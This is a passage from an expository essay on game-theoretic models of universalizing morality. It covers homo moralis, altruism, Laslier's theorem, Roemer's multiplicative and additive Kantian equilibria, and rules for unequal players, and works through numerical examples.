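With a temptation of 2.5, this average is only 1.25, and the thresholds stay at 1/3 and 1/2. Laslier mentions a temptation of 3.5 as a case where the labels matter. Without them, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium once κ reaches 0.6. With them, taking turns at exploitation averages 1.75, not much less than the 2 that both players get from cooperating. A player who cooperates only as Left averages 2.75 against someone who always cooperates. Her utility from this plan is 2.75 − κ, so she prefers to cooperate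 in both roles only if κ is at least 0.75. At κ = 0.7, two players could therefore sustain cooperation without the labels but not with them.

### When the seller sells

The defective good is an easier case, since the buyer has nothing to decide. Let the seller start with *e*₁ points and the buyer with *e*₂. A sale gives the seller a gain of *G* and costs the buyer a loss of *L*. Write *x* = 1 if a player plans to sell and *x* = 0 if she plans to keep the good, and *y* for the other player's plan in the same way. Her average payoff is

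½(*e*₁ + *xG*) + ½(*e*₂ − *yL*)

If she universalizes her plan, *y* becomes *x*:

½(*e*₁ + *xG*) + ½(*e*₂ − *xL*)

She gives these the weights 1 − κ and κ and compares selling with keeping. The gain is in both expressions and so counts in full. The loss depends on her own plan only in the second, so it counts with weight κ. Planning to sell changes her utility by ½(*G* − κ*L*), and she sells if

*G* ≥ κ*L*

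The loss gets a smaller weight because her own restraint can't protect her if she turns out to be the buyer. Her plan hurts her only in the imagined case where he follows it too.

In the first version, the seller gains 15 and the buyer loses 10, so she would refuse only if κ were above 1.5. Since κ can't be higher than 1, every homo moralis sells. In the second version, she gains 10 and he loses 90, and she sells only if κ is at most 1/9. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe used twenty versions in all, and five of them show how widely the limit varies:

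| Seller's gain | Buyer's loss | She sells if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 1 (she always sells) |
| 15 | 30 | 1/2 |
| 50 | 140 | 5/14 |
| 10 | 90 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 160 | 1/32 |

Only the ratio of the seller's gain to the buyer's loss matters. A seller with κ = 0.3 would make the buyer lose 140 points in order to gain 50, but she wouldn't make him lose 90 in order to gain 10. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe also allow for a dislike of ending up ahead of the other player, which the table leaves out. This dislike would make her more reluctant in every row.

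Each version has one limit, whereas the prisoner's dilemma had two, because what she gains by selling doesn't depend on what the other player plans to do as the seller. In the second version the limit is κ = 1/9, where selling and keeping are worth 195 each if he plans to keep the good and 155 each if he plans to sell it. She can therefore decide without guessing his plan.

The condition depends on the coin being fair. If a seller thinks she had only a one-in-four chance of being the buyer, the imagined loss counts a third as much relative to the gain, and she sells if *G* ≥ κ*L*/3. In the second version, this raises the limit on κ from 1/9 to 1/3. If it never occurs to her that she could have been the buyer, she sells whatever her κ is. Two equally moral sellers can therefore choose differently because only one takes seriously the possibility that the roles could have been reversed.

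In other decisions, κ can determine how much a player gives up, as well as whether she gives up anything. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which chance makes one player rich and the other poor, and the rich player may give away some of her wealth. Suppose the rich player has 100, the poor one has 20, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of her wealth, so that an extra unit matters more to the poor than to the rich. Homo moralis then gives until the poor player has κ times what the rich player keeps. At κ = 1, she gives 40 and both end with 60. At κ = ½, she gives 20, which leaves 80 and 40, as if she had partly insured herself against being the poor one. If κ is 1/5 or less, she gives nothing, because the poor player already has a fifth of what she has.

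### What changes and what stays the same

Homo moralis maximizes the universalized payoff without believing that the other player will copy her. The formula is nonetheless exactly the expected payoff of a player who believes that the other will copy her with probability κ and otherwise do what he was going to do anyway. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge the similarity to what psychologists call magical thinking, the false belief that one's own action influences what someone else does.

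If a woman with κ = 0.6 plays Laslier's prisoner's dilemma against a man with κ = 0, and each knows the other's κ, he will defect. Cooperating is worth 1.2 to her and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates, knowing that he will defect and she will get no points. A magical thinker might cooperate too, but she would be surprised when he defected.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player would do better by switching alone. He prefers 2.5 to the 2 he would get by cooperating, and she prefers 1.2 to 1. The equilibrium concept is standard, except that the players maximize the utilities in the formula, which need not match their payoffs. It also applies when players don't know each other's κ. In Alger and Weibull's model, a player knows how likely she is to meet each kind of person and what each kind does, but not which kind she is facing. She chooses what is best by her own standard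 against that mixture.

Long, by contrast, thinks that the Kantian choices of Laffont's people need not maximize their utility, because they never consider what they would get by changing their action alone. For a fully Kantian player, this disagreement is mostly about wording, since she works four hours on the beach whether we say that she has an unusual goal or that she has stopped pursuing her goals in the usual way. But treating the change as a change in her goal has a practical advantage, because the same equilibrium concept then covers players with any κ, including two players with different values of κ.

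The new goal is still a strange one by the standards of game theory, because it depends on outcomes that don't occur. Suppose that a player with κ = 0.4 is certain that the other will cooperate. If she cooperates too, both get 2, and if she defects, she gets 2.5 and he gets 0. Her utility is 2 from cooperating and 1.9 from defecting, so she cooperates. Now raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 1.5. Neither of her possible outcomes changes, because he is still going to cooperate. But her utility from defecting also depends on what she would get if both defected, so it rises to 2.1, and she defects. A player looking for her best response would have defected in both cases, and one who also cared about the other's points would have had no reason to change her choice.

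## Is it the same as caring about the other player?

A seller might keep the defective good because she would not want anyone to sell it to her, or because she cares about the buyer. Economists usually model a seller who cares about the buyer as an altruist, who maximizes her own payoff plus α times the buyer's payoff, where α is a weight between 0 and 1. In this decision, both kinds of seller make the same choices.

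### When only one player acts

In the second version of the sale, an altruist values selling at 210 + 100α and keeping at 200 + 190α. She sells if 10 is at least 90α, so α can be at most 1/9. For any gain *G* and loss *L*, she sells if

*G* ≥ α*L*

This is the role-reverser's condition with α in place of κ, so every limit on κ in the earlier table also applies to α. As long as the role-reverser considers the roles equally likely, nobody could tell a seller with κ = 0.3 from one with α = 0.3 by watching them decide.

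Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe call altruism consequentialist because it depends on what the other player will actually get, and universalizing counterfactual because it depends on a case the seller only imagines. The two motives lead to different choices if the seller thinks she had only a one-in-four chance of being the buyer. That belief raises the role-reverser's limit in the second version to 1/3, but the altruist's limit stays at 1/9 because the buyer loses 90 points however the roles were assigned. Experimenters have used this difference to try to tell the motives apart.

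A seller who dislikes ending up ahead can also look like an altruist. If she has no other moral concern and subtracts β times her lead from her payoff, she sells when *G* ≥ β(*G* + *L*), exactly as an altruist with α = β/(1 − β) would. In the second version, she sells only if β is at most 1/10.

The resemblance depends on her being the richer player. Suppose instead that she has 100 points and the buyer has 250, and that a sale again gives her 10 and takes 90 from him. She has fewer points than he does both before and after the sale, so a dislike of being ahead gives her no reason to refuse it. An altruist with α above 1/9 and a role-reverser with κ above 1/9 both still keep the good.

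### Laslier's theorem

The match between κ and α extends to games in which both players act. Laslier starts from a symmetrized game between two players with the same κ. Suppose both follow the same plan, *s*₀ as the seller and *b*₀ as the buyer, and neither would gain by changing it. This is a symmetric equilibrium. If one of them considers changing only her selling plan to *s*, her utility is

(1 − κ)[½ *S*(*s*, *b*₀) + ½ *B*(*s*₀, *b*₀)] + κ[½ *S*(*s*, *b*₀) + ½ *B*(*s*, *b*₀)]

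The seller's payoff appears in both brackets with weights that add up to one, so the expression simplifies to

½ *S*(*s*, *b*₀) + ½ κ*B*(*s*, *b*₀) + ½ (1 − κ)*B*(*s*₀, *b*₀)

The last term doesn't depend on *s*, so she chooses *s* to maximize the seller's payoff plus κ times the buyer's, as an altruistic seller with α = κ would. The same steps work for her buying plan. Since she has no reason to change either half of the plan, *s*₀ and *b*₀ are also best responses for two altruists who know their roles. Every symmetric equilibrium among universalizing players is therefore an equilibrium among altruists with the same weight. Laslier's 2023 version of the theorem covers pure strategies, meaning plans without randomizing.

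Once a coin assigns the roles, the player's average payoff already puts the seller's and the buyer's payoffs on one scale. This is true even though, as Laslier observes, the homo moralis formula never compares different people's payoffs, whereas altruism adds them up.

### Changing half a plan or all of it

The converse of the theorem is false because some equilibria among altruists are not equilibria among universalizing players. Laslier shows this with the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2.5.

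If two altruists cooperate, each values the result at 2 + 2α. An altruist who defects against a cooperator values the result at 2.5, because the other player gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium once α reaches 1/4. If both defect, each values the result at 1 + α. A player who switched to cooperation alone would value the result at 2.5α, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium until α exceeds 2/3. For universalizing players, the corresponding thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2.

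Labeling the players Left and Right shows where the extra strictness comes from. The table gives a universalizing player's utility from each kind of plan in two situations.

| Her plan | Partner always cooperates, κ = 0.3 | Partner always defects, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 2 | 1.2 |
| Cooperate in one role, defect in the other | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| Defect in both roles | 2.05 | 1 |

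At κ = 0.3, she would not switch from cooperating to defecting in just one role, but she would switch in both. Defecting in one role raises her actual average by a quarter of a point but lowers her universalized payoff from 2 to 1.25, since she imagines a defector meeting a cooperator. Defecting in the second role as well raises her actual average by another quarter point and lowers her universalized payoff only from 1.25 to 1. The first switch is a net loss, but the second gains more than enough to make up for it.

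At κ = 0.6, the same effect favors cooperation. Against a constant defector, cooperating in only one role would make her worse off by her own standard, but cooperating in both would make her better off.

An altruist never faces this kind of all-or-nothing choice. Her action as Left is paired only with the other player's action as Right, so she can choose for each role separately. If neither change is worth making alone, making both isn't worthwhile either. A universalizing player imagines her own Left action paired with her own Right action, so the value of changing one depends on the other. The two motives agree completely in the sale because there is only one action to change.

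Laslier concludes that universalization behind the veil implies altruism but is stronger. "Stronger" refers to the conditions for an equilibrium, not to how kind the players are. With a weight of 0.3, two altruists can sustain cooperation but two universalizing players cannot.

The theorem also depends on the labels. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares the two motives in prisoner's dilemmas without labels. An altruist weighs her gain from defecting against the other player's loss. A moralist (the paper's name for homo moralis) weighs the same gain against the difference between her payoffs when she defects alone and when both defect. If defecting against a cooperator pays 3.5, the defector gains 1.5, the cooperator loses 2, and the difference is 2.5. The altruist therefore needs α of at least 0.75 to cooperate, while the moralist needs κ of at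 least 0.6. With labels, the moralist's threshold is also 0.75, as the theorem requires.

### Leaving a bad convention

Altruism and universalization differ most sharply when players need to coordinate. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ.

If both players have settled on B, an altruist who considers switching compares 1 + α for staying with 0 for choosing A alone. She stays however large α is, because switching would hurt her partner as much as it would hurt her. The two players always get the same payoff in this game, so caring about the other player multiplies each of her payoffs by 1 + α and leaves the ranking of her options unchanged.

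If a universalizing player is certain that her partner will choose B, she values A at 2κ, because A would actually earn her nothing but would earn her 2 if both chose it. She values B at 1, so she chooses A once κ is above 1/2, even though she knows that both will then get nothing. Alger and Weibull find the same rule for any number of players who all have the same κ. If coordinating on A pays *a* and coordinating on B pays *b*, everyone choosing B is an equilibrium only if κ is at most *b*/*a*.

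Even players who cared only about each other could remain at B. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) discusses Berge equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is as high as the others can make it, given what that player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this leads to mutual cooperation, as full universalization does. In the coordination game, however, both choosing B is also a Berge equilibrium, because the best way to help someone who has chosen B is to choose B too.

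Whether it is good to leave B depends on what other people do. Suppose ten people play this game, and each gets 2 for every other person who chooses A if she chooses A, or 1 for every other person who chooses B if she chooses B. If all choose B, each gets 9. Now suppose one of them has κ = 0.6 and the rest care only about themselves. She values A at 10.8 and B at 9, so she switches. She then gets 0, the others get 8 each, and none of them has a reason to follow her. An altruist would have stayed in B, because switching alone lowers everyone's payoff.

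But in a group with varied degrees of morality, one person's switch can start a cascade. When A's payoff is four times B's, Alger and Weibull calculate that a self-interested person switches once about 20% of the others have. Someone with κ = 0.1 needs about 14%, and someone with κ above 1/4 will go first. If a fifth of the group will go first, everyone else eventually follows, even if they are all purely self-interested.

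In two of their examples with 100 people, one cascade starts faster but stops after 21 people have switched, because everyone left is waiting for at least 22 to switch. The other starts with one person and reaches all 100 in six rounds. Altruists can't start a cascade like this, because each of them waits for as many others as a self-interested person would.

### Large groups and long relationships

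When people contribute to something they all share, the two motives often lead to the same equilibrium. Alger and Weibull consider a group in which each person's payoff is the square root of the total contribution minus the square of her own contribution. If moralists give morality the same weight that altruists give other people's payoffs, both contribute the same amount, whatever the size of the group.

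A small weight on other people's benefits matters more in a larger group. Self-interested people contribute about 0.31 each in a group of two, but only about 0.09 in a group of 100, because each relies on the others. If everyone gives others' benefits a weight of 0.1, they contribute about 0.34 each in the group of two and 0.42 in the group of 100. The weight has a larger effect in the group of 100 because each person counts a tenth of the benefit her contribution brings to each of 99 others.

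The two cottage owners on the beach also work the same number of hours in equilibrium whether they are altruists or moralists, but the two types would react differently to a neighbor who did too little. If he works only one hour, a full altruist (α = 1) works five and a half, because the beach still needs clearing and both of them would benefit. Homo kantiensis works four hours whatever her neighbor does. Grillo describes universalization in such dilemmas as the basis of a duty to do one's part, and distinguishes it from a direct concern for others' welfare. The example fits this description, since only the altruist makes up part of the work her neighbor failed to do.

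Both motives can damage cooperation between people who meet repeatedly. Self-interested players can keep cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if each threatens to defect forever once the other defects. In Alger and Weibull's example, each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. The threat works between self-interested players if each round matters to them at least half as much as the one before.

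Altruists with α = ½ can't sustain cooperation by threatening to defect. Each values defecting against a cooperator at 10 and cooperating with one at 9, so she would defect unless the threat deterred her. But she values cooperating with a defector at 5 and defecting against one at 3, so she wouldn't carry out the threat herself. Alger and Weibull show that altruists have this problem whenever α is between 1/4 and 2/3.

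Alger and Weibull conclude that in games like this one, moralists with any κ can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough, but this doesn't follow from their own conditions. For these payoffs, a moralist is tempted to defect if κ is below 1/2 and unwilling to punish if κ is above 1/3, so between 1/3 and 1/2 she is both. At κ = 0.4, she values cooperating with a defector at 2.4 and defecting at 2, so her threat to punish is empty too. This range is narrower than the altruists'. In a second example, where two people repeatedly share goods, Alger and Weibull find that self-interested pairs sustain cooperation most easily and moralists least easily, with altruists in between.

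### How the total is divided

If each player is equally likely to have either role, each expects 125 of 250 points, however the points are divided. Suppose a sale would raise the seller's points from 150 to 200 and lower the buyer's from 100 to 50. A seller with κ = 1 is indifferent, because the universalized payoff depends on the total but not on the gap between the two players. A seller with a lower κ would make the sale.

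Altruists who count points are also indifferent to the gap between the players' points, as the theorem suggests, but someone who dislikes inequality is not. If a player has 100 points and may give some to a person who has none, an altruist or a universalizing player with a weight below 1 keeps everything. A player whose dislike of being ahead is above ½ gives away half, because each point she gives lowers her total by one but narrows the gap by two.

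*Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) combines these motives in one formula and shows how universalization can also favor equality. If an extra point matters less to a person the more points she has, the universalized payoff is highest when both players get the same amount, which is why the rich player with κ = 1 gave until both had 60. An altruist who values the other person's points in this way shares just as much. Both then prefer equal shares because an extra point matters more to whoever has fewer, and neither objects to inequality itself.

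The difference is clearer in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A dislike of having less than the proposer can make a responder turn down money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe show that universalization alone cannot make a responder do this for any κ below 1, although it does lead proposers to make more generous offers when extra money matters less to those who have more.

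In their formula, universalization nevertheless makes an envious player reject more offers. Suppose the players divide 10 euros and he counts each euro by which he falls behind as a loss of 0.15 euros. With κ = 0 he accepts anything above about 1.15 euros, but with κ = ½ he accepts only offers above about 1.88, provided he would offer at least that much himself. This happens because the formula gives his actual payoff a weight of only 1 − κ but leaves his envy at full weight. If it reduced both in the same proportion, the minimum he accepts would stay the same.

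Universalization also links the offers a player would make to the offers he would refuse. A plan to propose 2 euros but refuse anything below 3 has a universalized payoff of zero, like the trader's plan to ask for 45 and pay no more than 30. Neither caring about the other player nor envying him creates this link.

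## What counts as doing the same thing when the players are unequal?

A plan for both roles lets a seller and a buyer follow one principle while doing different things. Economists have also extended universalization to unequal players in other ways. These extensions can lead to different choices because they rest on different ideas of what counts as doing the same thing in different positions.

### Two friends, two places to go

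Two friends want to spend an evening together but can't contact each other beforehand. She prefers a concert and he prefers a film. If both go to the concert, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to the film, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different places, neither gets anything. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes.

Suppose each of them asks "What if we both did this?", where "this" means going to a particular place. She would get 2 if both went to the concert, so she goes there. He goes to the film for the same reason, and they miss each other.

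The two actions can also be named "go to my favorite" and "go to yours". The friends then miss each other if both go to their own favorite, and also if both go to the other's. She had a clear answer when the actions were named after places, and now she has none, although only the names have changed. Renaming the actions never changes a best response. If she expects him at the film, she does best to go to the film, whatever that action is called.

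Salonia shows that this labeling problem can arise even in a game that looks symmetric. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise both get nothing. A universalizing player chooses left, because both players would get nothing if both chose middle or both chose right. But if one player's "middle" and "right" traded names, all three actions would be equally good to a universalizing player.

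For the friends' game, Salonia reports, the economist John Roemer recommends the names "my favorite" and "yours" because they make the game symmetric. The friends can then universalize a probability. If each goes to their own favorite with probability *p*, they meet when exactly one of them does so, and each expects

2*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest at *p* = ½, where each expects 0.75.

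Salonia prefers not to rely on names, which mean nothing in most economic models, and proposes comparing what people give up. Each player starts from the outcome she likes best and holds the other player's action fixed there. Her sacrifice in taking any action is how much it lowers her payoff from that outcome. To universalize, she imagines the other player making an equal sacrifice from *his* best outcome.

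Her highest payoff is 2, when both friends are at the concert. If he is certain to be there and she goes with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 2*p*, so she sacrifices 2(1 − *p*). Likewise, he sacrifices 2(1 − *p*) if he goes to the film with probability *p*. Their sacrifices are therefore equal when they are equally likely to go to their own favorites. The best probability is again one half, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.75. Salonia's working paper gives 1.5 each, but they could average that only if they always met, and they meet half the time.

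A plan for both roles does better. It might be "go to the concert, whichever of the two I am" or "go to the film, whichever of the two I am", and either plan averages 1.5 over the two roles. Each plan sends both friends to the same place, and new names make no difference, because the plan says what each person does. But a fully universalizing player has no reason to prefer one plan to the other. If she adopts the concert plan and he adopts the film plan, they miss each other as before. The rule also ignores the fact that one of them always gets 2 and the other always gets 1.

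Under equal sacrifice the friends do equally well, but each expects only 0.75. Both would do better to settle on either place, since even the friend who gives way gets 1 if they meet. Grillo also objects that each player works out her sacrifice while holding the other's action fixed, so the sacrifices they end up making can differ from the ones they planned. In this game, each friend plans to give up 1 but ends up, on average, 1.25 below her best outcome.

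Equal sacrifice also needs a common scale for payoffs. Suppose her payoffs were ten times as large, 20 for the concert and 10 for the film, while his stayed the same. The most he can sacrifice is 2, which means always going to the concert. For her, a sacrifice of 2 means going to the concert nine times out of ten. Both like this largest equal sacrifice best, so they end up at the concert nine times out of ten, even though multiplying her payoffs by ten would not change any of her choices among gambles. Salonia acknowledges that different scales can push the rule to such extremes, and suggests rescaling the payoffs first as a partial remedy.

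### Changing everyone's action in the same way

Going to a concert is all-or-nothing, but many actions are amounts, such as hours of work or sums of money, and Roemer's theory is mainly about these. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, the theory's plainest form, everyone does the same amount and nobody would prefer that everyone did a different amount. When people differ, there is usually no such equilibrium. For example, the two cottage owners disagreed about the right number of hours once one enjoyed a clean beach more than the other.

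Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, therefore has people universalize a *change* in what they are doing. A set of actions is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to multiply their action by the same factor. A fisher who is thinking of fishing 5% longer asks whether she would like everyone on the lake to fish 5% longer. If player *i*'s payoff is *uᵢ* and the players' actions are *x*₁ to *xₙ*, the condition is that, for every player,

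*uᵢ*(*rx*₁, …, *rxₙ*) is highest at *r* = 1

Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, also describes a hunter who would like a two-hour nap and asks how he would feel if everyone took one. This leads to an additive Kantian equilibrium, where no player would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount:

*uᵢ*(*x*₁ + *r*, …, *xₙ* + *r*) is highest at *r* = 0

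Both rules allow people to do different amounts, and neither requires comparing one person's payoffs with another's. Both can settle the disagreement between the cottage owners, but in different ways. The table uses the earlier formula with her benefit from a clean beach doubled and everything else unchanged.

| Outcome | Her hours | His hours | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.8 | 2.4 | 97.9 | 54.7 |
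| Multiplicative Kantian equilibrium | 5.2 | 3.7 | 107.2 | 53.6 |
| Additive Kantian equilibrium | 6 | 3 | 99 | 58.5 |

She benefits more from the multiplicative rule, but he is slightly worse off under it than if both had chosen best responses. Both gain under the additive rule. Neither owner could object that the other was asking for special treatment, since under either rule everyone changes in the same way.

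### Why the outcome is efficient

Roemer's main result is that these equilibria are Pareto efficient in a large class of games, meaning that no other combination of actions would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

To see why, suppose a woman and a man fish the same lake, and each does worse the more the other fishes. Suppose also that 4 hours for her and 6 for him is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Someone now proposes 3 hours for her and 5 for him, claiming that one of them would gain and neither would lose.

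The proposal cuts her time by a quarter and his by only a sixth. Cutting both by a quarter would leave her at 3 hours and him at 4.5. She fishes for 3 hours either way, but he fishes less after the equal cut, so she prefers it to the proposal. If she also liked the proposal at least as well as the original hours, she would prefer the equal cut to the original hours. But the original hours are an equilibrium, so she can't prefer that everyone fish a quarter less. The proposal must therefore make her worse off.

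This argument works against any proposal and for any number of fishers. We pick the person whose time the proposal multiplies by the smallest factor, and compare the proposal with multiplying everyone's time by that factor. If the factor is the same for everyone, the proposal is a common rescaling, which nobody wants. When people contribute to something they share, we instead pick the person whose contribution is multiplied by the largest factor. For additive equilibria, the same argument works with hours added or removed in place of factors.

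The proof assumes that each player always gains, or always loses, when others do more. In the multiplicative case, it also assumes that everyone contributes something. A group in which nobody contributes passes the multiplicative test however much everyone would gain from helping, because doubling contributions of zero leaves them at zero.

Roemer goes further and asks whether a different division of the catch could make everyone better off. The answer depends on which kind of change people universalize. If fishers keep what they catch and everyone fishes 1% longer, each fisher's share of the total catch stays the same. She gets that share of the extra fish and does the same share of the extra work, so she weighs an hour of her work against what an hour adds to the total catch. If she considered changing only her own hours, she would also count fish that the others would otherwise have caught.

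Hunters who split the meat equally get this result from the additive rule. If ten hunters each hunt for an extra hour, each receives a tenth of what the ten extra hours bring in, which is about what one extra hour adds. No redistribution of the fish or the meat could then make everyone better off. Hunters using the multiplicative rule would not generally do this well. Roemer shows that each mixture of the two ways of sharing also has a matching rule, and that no other way of sharing does.

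People would therefore have to know which question suits their way of sharing. Roemer thinks that many people ask which action they would like everyone to take, but he calls the multiplicative and additive versions "not natural" and doesn't claim that any society has discovered them. He offers them as advice a planner might give to a fishing community.

The advice is hardest to apply when actions aren't amounts. A player can scale the *probability* of going to the concert, but *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) finds that extending Kantian equilibria to games with finite lists of actions is problematic, because the equilibria can be very hard to compute and players can lose a lot if they fail to coordinate.

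### A richer and a poorer contributor

A person can have good reason to refuse an efficient outcome. Grillo illustrates this with two people, with incomes of 1 and 3, who can contribute to something they share. Each person's payoff is the sum of the two contributions, multiplied by the income she has left.

In the only Nash equilibrium, the poorer player gives nothing and the richer gives 1.5. The poorer player gets 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the richer gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Both could do better if the richer player gave a little more and the poorer gave something too.

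If each gives the amount they would want both to give, she gives 0.5 and he gives 1.5. She imagines a total of 1 and he imagines a total of 3, so both are mistaken about the result. If they instead universalize a fraction of income, each wants both to give half. The contributions are again 0.5 and 1.5, but now both foresee them. The total of 2 is efficient, and the payoffs are 1 for her and 3 for him. Her payoff is half a point lower than in the Nash equilibrium, where she gave nothing.

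Giving half of income is also the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, since multiplying both contributions by a common factor keeps his at three times hers. No additive equilibrium exists. In the only candidate, she gives nothing and he gives 2. She can't give less, so only he could cut his contribution, and he would want to.

Bilodeau and Gravel (2004), in *Voluntary provision of a public good and individual morality*, earlier defined morality as choosing what leads to the best outcome when properly universalized. Grillo explains their main result using the Lindahl equilibrium, a standard benchmark in public goods theory. In this equilibrium, each person pays their own price per unit of the shared good, and the prices add up to the unit cost and lead everyone to want the same amount. Here the prices are 0.25 for the poorer player and 0.75 for the richer, and both want a total of 2. Bilodeau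 and Gravel prove that if the game meets certain technical conditions, one can always define which contributions are equivalent so that universalizing players choose their Lindahl contributions.

In this example, one can treat any contribution from him as equivalent to one a third as large from her. But Bilodeau and Gravel show only that a suitable sorting exists, not why those contributions should count as the same. Their rule also leaves the poorer player with 1. Nishimura, in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, finds that the Lindahl outcome for global pollution can likewise leave some participants worse off than if everyone had contributed as they pleased.

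Grillo thinks cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part, and so counts the players' actions as the same if together they give everyone an equal gain or loss relative to the Nash equilibrium. If she gives 0.1, for example, his matching contribution is about 1.68, and each gains about 0.10. If she gives 0.5, his matching contribution is about 2.22, and each loses about 0.14. Because their gains are always equal, both prefer the same pair of contributions, in which she gives 0.1875, he gives 1.8125, and each gains 0.125.

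Under a plan for both roles, a fully universalizing player in this game wants the highest average payoff over the two roles, and any contributions that add up to 2 achieve it. Under equal sacrifice, each player starts from their best possible payoff. Hers is 3, when he gives everything and she gives nothing, and his is 4, when she gives everything and he gives 1. If each makes the sacrifice by giving more, both prefer a sacrifice of about 0.56, with her giving 0.25 and him giving 1.75.

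| Rule | She gives | He gives | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses (Nash) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same fraction of income; multiplicative Kantian; Bilodeau and Gravel | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Equal gain | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |
| Plan for both roles | 0 to 1 | the rest of 2 | 2 to 0 | 2 to 4 |

Every rule below the first leads to an efficient total, and they differ only in who pays for it. Equal sacrifice, which wasted half the friends' evenings, wastes nothing here and gives the whole improvement to the richer player.

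Only the equal-gain rule guarantees that neither player loses, and Grillo shows that its outcome is also efficient under fairly mild conditions on which payoffs are possible. The guarantee holds because the rule measures gains relative to the Nash equilibrium, so the result is only as fair as that equilibrium. A player who would do well without cooperation keeps that advantage.

The equal-gain rule can also be awkward to use. If the richer player considers giving 1, no contribution by the poorer player would make their gains equal, so he can't universalize that choice. If she considers giving 0.1875, he could match her gain by giving either 1.8125 or 0.1875, but the smaller amount would leave both about 1.2 points below the Nash equilibrium. Grillo assumes that players have the larger amount in mind, which is reasonable because both prefer that outcome. The rule gives no answer for the two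 friends, because there is no single outcome to measure their gains from.

Equal gains are also meaningful only if one person's payoffs can be compared with another's. Doubling the richer player's numbers would make the rule give her two-thirds of the total improvement instead of half. Grillo avoids this comparison in a second version of the rule. The players first agree on an efficient outcome that benefits both, and then count actions as alike if they bring each player the same fraction of the way there. Doubling one player's numbers doesn't change these fractions. But universalizing doesn't help the players choose among the efficient outcomes that benefit both, which is the part of the problem they are most likely to argue about.

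### Where to start counting

Multiplicative and additive Kantian equilibria avoid comparing players' payoffs but have to compare their actions. Sher (2020) raises this objection in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*. As Salonia summarizes it, these equilibria require the numbers attached to actions to mean the same for everyone. Salonia thinks universalization among unequal players always requires some comparison of this kind. In a symmetric game, players who do the same thing also get the same payoff, so nobody has to choose between comparing actions and comparing payoffs.

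The multiplicative Kantian rule gives the same result whatever units people count in. If one fisher counts in hours and another in minutes, both mean the same thing by "5% more". The additive rule does depend on units, because "ten more" could mean ten hours or ten minutes. However, the additive rule isn't affected by where people start counting, while the multiplicative rule is, because doubling the hours someone works is different from doubling the hours she works beyond the first three.

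The point from which contributions are counted can determine whether the poorer contributor gains or loses. If the two players in Grillo's example count only what they give beyond their Nash contributions (0 for her and 1.5 for him), she gives 0.2 and he gives 1.8 in the multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Neither player would do better if her 0.2 and his extra 0.3 were multiplied by the same factor. The payoffs are 1.6 for her and 2.4 for him, so both players gain, whereas counting from zero gave 1 and 3. If she counted from zero and he counted from about 1.54, the equilibrium would be the one that the equal-gain rule selects.

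Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, prove that in a standard class of games, any efficient outcome in which everyone does something is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium for some choice of starting points. With two players, this is because there is a direction at any such outcome in which a small change in both actions leaves both players almost exactly as well off as before. If the starting point lies on a line through the outcome in that direction, multiplying everyone's actions by a common factor only moves the players along the line, and neither can gain from this.

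Sloev and Lianos consider this an advantage. A society could choose a starting point that leads to the outcome it finds fairest, and people who universalize from there would reach it without further direction. They suggest that people may agree more easily on minimum standards than on final shares. But the theorem means that the multiplicative rule can support almost any efficient division, including very unfair ones. The poorer contributor can't work out how much to give just by asking what would happen if everyone scaled their contribution. She also has to know the starting point, and she and the richer player have opposite interests in where it is set.

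Starting points also matter when only one player universalizes. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* studies a game in which each person's payoff is proportional to the total contribution, minus a cost that rises at an increasing rate with their own contribution. Suppose the payoff is the total minus half the square of one's own contribution. Two players who choose best responses give 1 each and get 1.5 each. If one of them applies the multiplicative test from zero while the other keeps giving 1, she gives about 1.62, which lowers her payoff to 1.31 and raises his to 2.12.

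If she counts from the Nash level instead, his contribution is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. She can therefore no longer imagine him giving more when she does, so her test becomes an ordinary best response and she gives 1 as well. This protects her from exploitation, but only because she stops universalizing with players who don't do the same. Two universalizing players can still reach the efficient outcome, in which both give 2 and get 2, but they also have another equilibrium, in which neither gives more than 1.

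### Choosing a scale to gain an advantage

A player who can choose the scale may choose one that suits her. *Moral Geometry* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a universalizing player who announces her scale before facing someone who chooses a best response. She must stick to that scale and apply it to both players' actions. She may stretch some parts of it and compress others, as long as larger actions still get larger numbers.

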